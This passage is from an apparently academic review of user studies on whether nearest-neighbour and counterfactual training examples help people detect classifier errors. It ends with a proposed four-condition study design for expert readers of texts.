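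A likely reason is that the nearest images from a wrongly predicted class make the mistake look reasonable. Typical images of that class look less like the query, so the mismatch is easier to see. The retrieval method has the same weakness, because the factual example for a wrong prediction is the closest available text in the wrong class. A counterfactual might offset this, but the participants saw none.

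It is less clear that the choice of similar images mattered. The researchers ranked the training images by how much they differed from the median image of the predicted class, in the regions most important for that class. This formula uses nothing about the query except its predicted class, so if the program ranked the whole class this way, every query with the same prediction would have come with the same three images. A reminder of what the class normally looks like may have been enough. The study also had no group without examples, so either kind of example could be worse than none.

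Earlier experiments did include a group that saw no examples. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) found in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* that examples affected only how people viewed the errors. With ordinary Arabic numerals, people shown nearest neighbours rated the wrong predictions as more correct than people shown no examples did, but still recognised them as wrong. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 people. Trust also fell once the error rate rose above 4%.

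People may rate an error as more correct after seeing a similar training image because they can read the digit and now find the mistake more forgivable, which is harmless and perhaps a sign of understanding. But they may also do so because they can't read the digit and believe the classifier. Studies of error detection should therefore ask people for their own answer as well as a rating.

### Deceptive hotel reviews

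The closest test of showing a factual together with a counterfactual is a text study, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The classifier, a linear SVM using word counts, was 87% accurate. In each condition, 80 people judged 20 reviews each. Some saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the training set, in effect one factual and one counterfactual.

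| Shown with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted class | 61.9% |
| Predicted class and the two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted class and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Predicted class and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Showing the two similar reviews without the predicted class gave no significant improvement over showing nothing. It also took the longest, averaging 14.4 minutes for the whole task, compared with 8.3 minutes for showing the prediction and accuracy statement.

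When shown with the predicted class, the two reviews raised accuracy by nearly 8 points. This gain alone is not good evidence for the method, because the classifier was far better at the task than the participants, and anything that made them follow it more would have raised their accuracy. Lai and Tan found that the examples did make people follow it more, with no significant difference between how often people with examples followed right and wrong predictions.

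The results for highlighted words allow a closer check. Participants followed 78.7% of the predictions and were right 72.5% of the time. By the formula above, the gap between these figures is (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*f*ᵂ), so

$$0.725-0.787=0.13\,(1-2f_W)$$

This gives *f*ᵂ ≈ 0.74 and *f*ᴿ ≈ 0.79, so people followed about 74% of the wrong predictions and 79% of the right ones. Someone who followed 78.7% of the predictions at random would have been right 71.2% of the time. The highlights therefore seem to have worked mainly by persuading people to follow the predictions.

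Random highlights also increased trust, with participants following 73.4% of the predictions. People followed the classifier more often when told it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Similar reviews could have increased trust just by adding detail. Lai and Tan tested random highlights but not random reviews, so their study can't show whether the similarity between the reviews mattered.

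### Neighbours that the classifier got wrong

Examples did help people resist wrong predictions in a smaller study with a different display. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions. Half guessed which of five professions a person had from a short online biography, and half guessed from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions came with highlighted or weighted features, and eight came with the two nearest training examples. Six of the 16 predictions were wrong.

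| Task | Alone | Prediction and features | Prediction and two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |

The classifiers were right on 62.5% of these cases, so people with examples did better than either people or classifiers alone. When the classifiers were wrong, seeing features made people less accurate than they had been alone, but seeing examples did not.

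The two examples could come from any class, and the screen showed both their true classes and what the classifier had predicted for them. Participants could therefore see whether it had failed on similar cases. The detailed results for the wrong predictions show how much this mattered:

| Neighbours that the classifier also got wrong | Right answers, biographies | Right answers, income |
|---|---|---|
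| Both | 9 of 10 | 11 of 13 |
| One | 4 of 13 | 1 of 9 |
| Neither | 6 of 16 | 3 of 17 |

In this study, the two neighbours were both misclassified only when the classifier's prediction was wrong, so two misclassified neighbours were a reliable warning. Without that warning, participants were wrong most of the time. This largely explains the conflict with the digit studies, where the neighbours tended to support the prediction, so people had little reason to doubt it.

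This is a good reason for the retrieval method to print the classifier's prediction next to each training text's label. It also makes it more important to list separately the close texts whose label and prediction disagree. A program that shows only texts the classifier got right would hide the most useful signal in this study.

When participants had first misjudged a biography that the classifier got right, they switched to the right answer less often with examples (58% of cases) than with highlighted words (72%), though these percentages come from only 24 and 18 cases. Part of the gain over working alone is due to the classifier's prediction, but the study can't show how much because no condition gave participants the prediction alone. The participants were also unusual in that 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI.

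The closest evidence of a reader noticing an overlooked similarity comes from the think-aloud recordings. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did its two neighbours, both biographies of professors. In four biography cases, people rightly overruled the classifier after commenting on a feature they had learned from the examples. Chen and colleagues did not check whether such features distinguish professors from teachers in other biographies. Participants also complained that highlighted words made them "think less", which supports reading the texts before turning on any highlights.

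### Predicting what the classifier will do

A developer may care more about predicting the classifier's next output than about knowing the right answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people make such predictions, using 32 undergraduates, film reviews and census records. One of the five methods they tested was a neural network that gives each text the class of the nearest learned prototype. To explain a prediction, it showed that prototype as a real training example, along with any important words.

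Students took two kinds of test. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with explanations and then predicted the classifier's output for new ones. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the classifier's prediction and the explanation, and then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. The classifier was right on half the inputs and wrong on the other half, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true class.

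| | Accuracy before explanations | Change with prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward test | 69.7% | −2.6 points |
| Counterfactual test | 63.1% | +9.5 points |

Only the second change was statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), and it combines film reviews with census records. For film reviews alone, with both tests combined, the change was +3.7 points, with a margin of error of almost 10 points. Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons of this kind across the five methods. If no method worked and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one passing the 5% threshold, so the result is promising but needs repeating.

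The difference between the tests makes sense, though. In the forward test, students had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some said was hard. In the counterfactual test, the example appeared next to the text they were judging. One original review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the classifier called it positive. The prototype was another review with a complaint followed by "but" and some praise. The edited version kept that pattern. Five of six responses with prototypes or feature weights correctly predicted that the classifier would still call it positive, up from three of six.

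Students also rated how well each explanation showed the classifier's reasons. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Favourable ratings, including those that volunteers gave *AIDE*, are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works.

*Proto-lm* (2023) reports that prototypes helped annotators predict a text classifier's output better than random prototypes did, on film reviews and on question–sentence pairs. The random control is a strength that most of these studies lack. However, the annotators saw prototypes for the same text whose output they had to predict, so an obviously positive review next to the query can give away the prediction without teaching anyone how the classifier works. To avoid this, Hase and Bansal tested people on texts whose explanations they had not seen.

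### When people see a different similarity

A good classifier can represent two items as similar even though they look unrelated to a person. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) measured how this mismatch affects people's decisions about images. Crowdworkers had to tell butterflies from moths, or chest X-rays with pneumonia from normal ones. They saw one labelled training image from each class but not the classifier's prediction.

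The researchers compared an ordinary classifier with one that they also trained on human judgements of similarity. For each judgement, a crowdworker saw a reference image *r* and chose which of two others looked more like it. If *p* is the chosen image and *n* the other, the training penalty is

$$\max\big(d(r,p)-d(r,n)+1,\;0\big)$$

where *d* is the distance between the network's representations. The penalty disappears once *p* is closer to *r* than *n* is by at least 1. The training gave equal weight to this penalty and to the usual one for wrong classifications.

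| Images shown, one from each class | Butterflies and moths | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest, classifier trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest from the predicted class and farthest from the other, ordinary classifier | 79.5% | 77.0% |

The ordinary classifier was over 97% accurate on both tasks, yet its nearest neighbours helped people no more than random images did for X-rays, and clearly less for butterflies and moths. The main problem was probably its counterfactuals, the nearest images from the other class. When the researchers replaced these with the farthest images from that class, people's accuracy rose by 19 points for butterflies and moths and 13 for X-rays. By contrast, when people compared the two classifiers' nearest images from the query's own class, they preferred the human-trained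 classifier's images only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths and 52% for X-rays.

If people pick the class of whichever example looks more like the query, a close counterfactual can mislead them. Liu and colleagues warn that showing the farthest counterfactual instead pushes people towards the classifier's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. They used farthest counterfactuals only to evaluate the representations.

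Training on human judgements is also hard to recommend for explaining an existing classifier. It produces a different classifier, so the retrieved examples no longer explain the original one. It could hide what the expert hoped to discover, because it trains the network to match similarities that people already see. Collecting the judgements would also take a lot of reading. The butterfly experiment used 4,000 judgements, and if each one involved three 250-word Latin passages, a philologist reading 250 words a minute would need 200 hours.

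### Real counterfactuals and closest ones

Retrieval restricts counterfactuals to real training examples. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested that restriction in a game where players fed imaginary aliens mixtures of five kinds of plant. The number of aliens grew or shrank depending on the mixture. After every second round, players saw which mixtures would have worked better. One group saw the smallest change that would have helped, whether or not the resulting mixture appeared in the training data. The other group saw only mixtures from the training data, which the researchers called plausible.

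The researchers expected people to learn more from the real, plausible mixtures. Of the 100 players recruited, 74 passed the checks on attention and effort. Among them, those who saw the closest counterfactuals instead had significantly more aliens in the last two of the 12 rounds. The two groups rated the feedback as equally useful. When asked which plants mattered, players who saw real mixtures were right on an average of about 3.2 of the five plants, compared with 2.9 for those who saw the closest counterfactuals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

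The result supports using small synthetic edits to show what would change a prediction. It is weaker evidence of how useful real documents are to experts, because the players had no background knowledge that could make a real mixture seem more credible than an invented one. With only five features, the players could also see every difference at once, which a philologist comparing two letters can't.

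### Experts and lay people

The best evidence on expertise comes from comparing how people judge familiar and unfamiliar material. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 English speakers a neural network's classifications of Arabic and Kannada digits, each with three nearest neighbours. Each set of digits included 12 correct classifications and nine wrong ones.

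| | Arabic digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Rated helpfulness of examples for wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The recognition rates exclude undecided answers. People missed most of the errors in the unfamiliar script, although they rated the examples for these errors slightly more helpful than those for Arabic digits. They spent about 15 seconds on a wrong prediction in either script. The same people judged both scripts, so differences between individuals can't explain the gap in recognition rates. But everyone saw examples every time, so the gap shows the value of knowing the material, and the study didn't test whether experts gain more from examples than novices do. Reading a digit is also a much simpler skill than attributing a letter or interpreting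 a clinical note.

Studies that compared actual experts with novices suggest something similar, though they tested other kinds of help. According to Ford and Keane, Bayer and colleagues found that explanations raised experts' trust in a decision-support system but not novices'. Nourani and colleagues found that experts trusted a system less if they saw its mistakes first, while novices overestimated its accuracy regardless of the order. Chen and colleagues cite a study of child welfare caseworkers in which less experienced staff followed a risk score more closely and senior staff did more of their own checking.

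An expert is therefore more likely to notice a wrong prediction without help, which leaves less for the examples to add. But experts are also better than lay readers at telling meaningful similarities from superficial ones. It is hard to guess which effect is larger. The crowdworkers in the hotel study did no better than chance on their own, so their results may not carry over to a physician who is already right 90% of the time.

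None of these studies gave factuals and counterfactuals together to people who read texts for a living, such as lawyers, clinicians, moderators or historians. Lai and Tan showed both, but to crowdworkers. The historians who tested Aeneas saw parallels but no examples from a rejected class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* names clinical triage and document review as settings for future tests.

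### A design for the missing study

A suitable study would give domain experts real query texts, including some that the classifier is known to have got wrong, under four conditions:

| Condition | Training texts shown with the query |
|---|---|
| No examples | None |
| Factuals only | The four nearest from the predicted class |
| Factuals with counterfactuals | The two nearest from the predicted class and the two nearest from another class |
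| Random same-class texts | Four random ones from the predicted class |

Keeping the number of examples at four prevents one condition from doing better just because it gives people more to read. The random texts should match the factuals in length and genre. If they help people as much as the factuals do, a reminder of what the class looks like is enough and the similarity search adds nothing. If factuals with counterfactuals help most, a follow-up should compare them with random texts from both classes, as Liu and colleagues did with images. Every training text should appear with its label and the classifier's prediction for it.

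Experts are scarce, so each should take part in all four conditions. The researchers could divide 40 query texts into four sets of ten, each with five right and five wrong predictions. They could then rotate the sets so that every text appears equally often in every condition. The order should vary too, since early mistakes may affect experts' trust. The researchers should tell participants that the study contains far more errors than normal use.

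The Latin SVM made only about four errors on its test passages, which is too few for this study. Training it ten times, with a different tenth of the 2,729 passages held out each time, would produce about 40. Philologists may also recognise famous passages, so the researchers should ask which ones they recognised and exclude their answers on those passages.

For each query, the expert first answers without help and rates their confidence. The screen then shows the prediction and any examples, and the expert gives a final answer. In the condition without examples, the expert also rereads the query, because rereading alone may correct some mistakes.

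The main outcome is error detection, measured by *f*ᴿ − *f*ᵂ, the share of right predictions that experts accept minus the share of wrong predictions that they accept. Suppose experts accept 80% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones without examples, and 65% and 25% with examples. The difference is 40 points in both cases, so the examples have made experts more likely to reject predictions, whether right or wrong, but no better at spotting errors.

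For an 80% chance of detecting a change δ in the share of wrong predictions that experts reject, each condition needs roughly

$$n\approx 2\,p(1-p)\left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2$$

judgements of wrong predictions, where *p* is the usual share rejected. With *p* = 0.5, a change of 10 points requires 392 judgements. Twenty-four experts with five wrong predictions per condition would provide 120, enough for a change of about 18 points. The formula treats the judgements as independent, which isn't quite true of several answers from one expert, so a small pilot should come first.

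The second outcome is how long each decision takes. With passages of 250 words, each expert would read about 40,000 words, which would take over three hours at 200 words a minute, and longer in medieval Latin. The study would therefore need several sessions, whereas moderators judging short comments could probably finish in one. If examples improve error detection slightly but make each decision take five times as long, they may be worth the extra time to a scholar working on one disputed letter but not to a moderator.

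The third outcome is the number of new hypotheses that survive a later check. After each query, experts write down any countable feature they had not associated with the class before. A colleague who doesn't know the experimental condition removes duplicates and anything already in the literature. The researchers then test the rest on new works, as described earlier. A feature that passes may still not cause anything. Tešić and Hahn (2022) point out that people regularly use counterfactuals to express causes, while most AI systems capture only associations.

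Few hypotheses are likely to pass. If each of the 24 experts proposed two per condition and one in 20 passed, each condition would have two or three, too few for a statistical comparison. The researchers should still publish each one with the texts that prompted it, so other scholars can check it.
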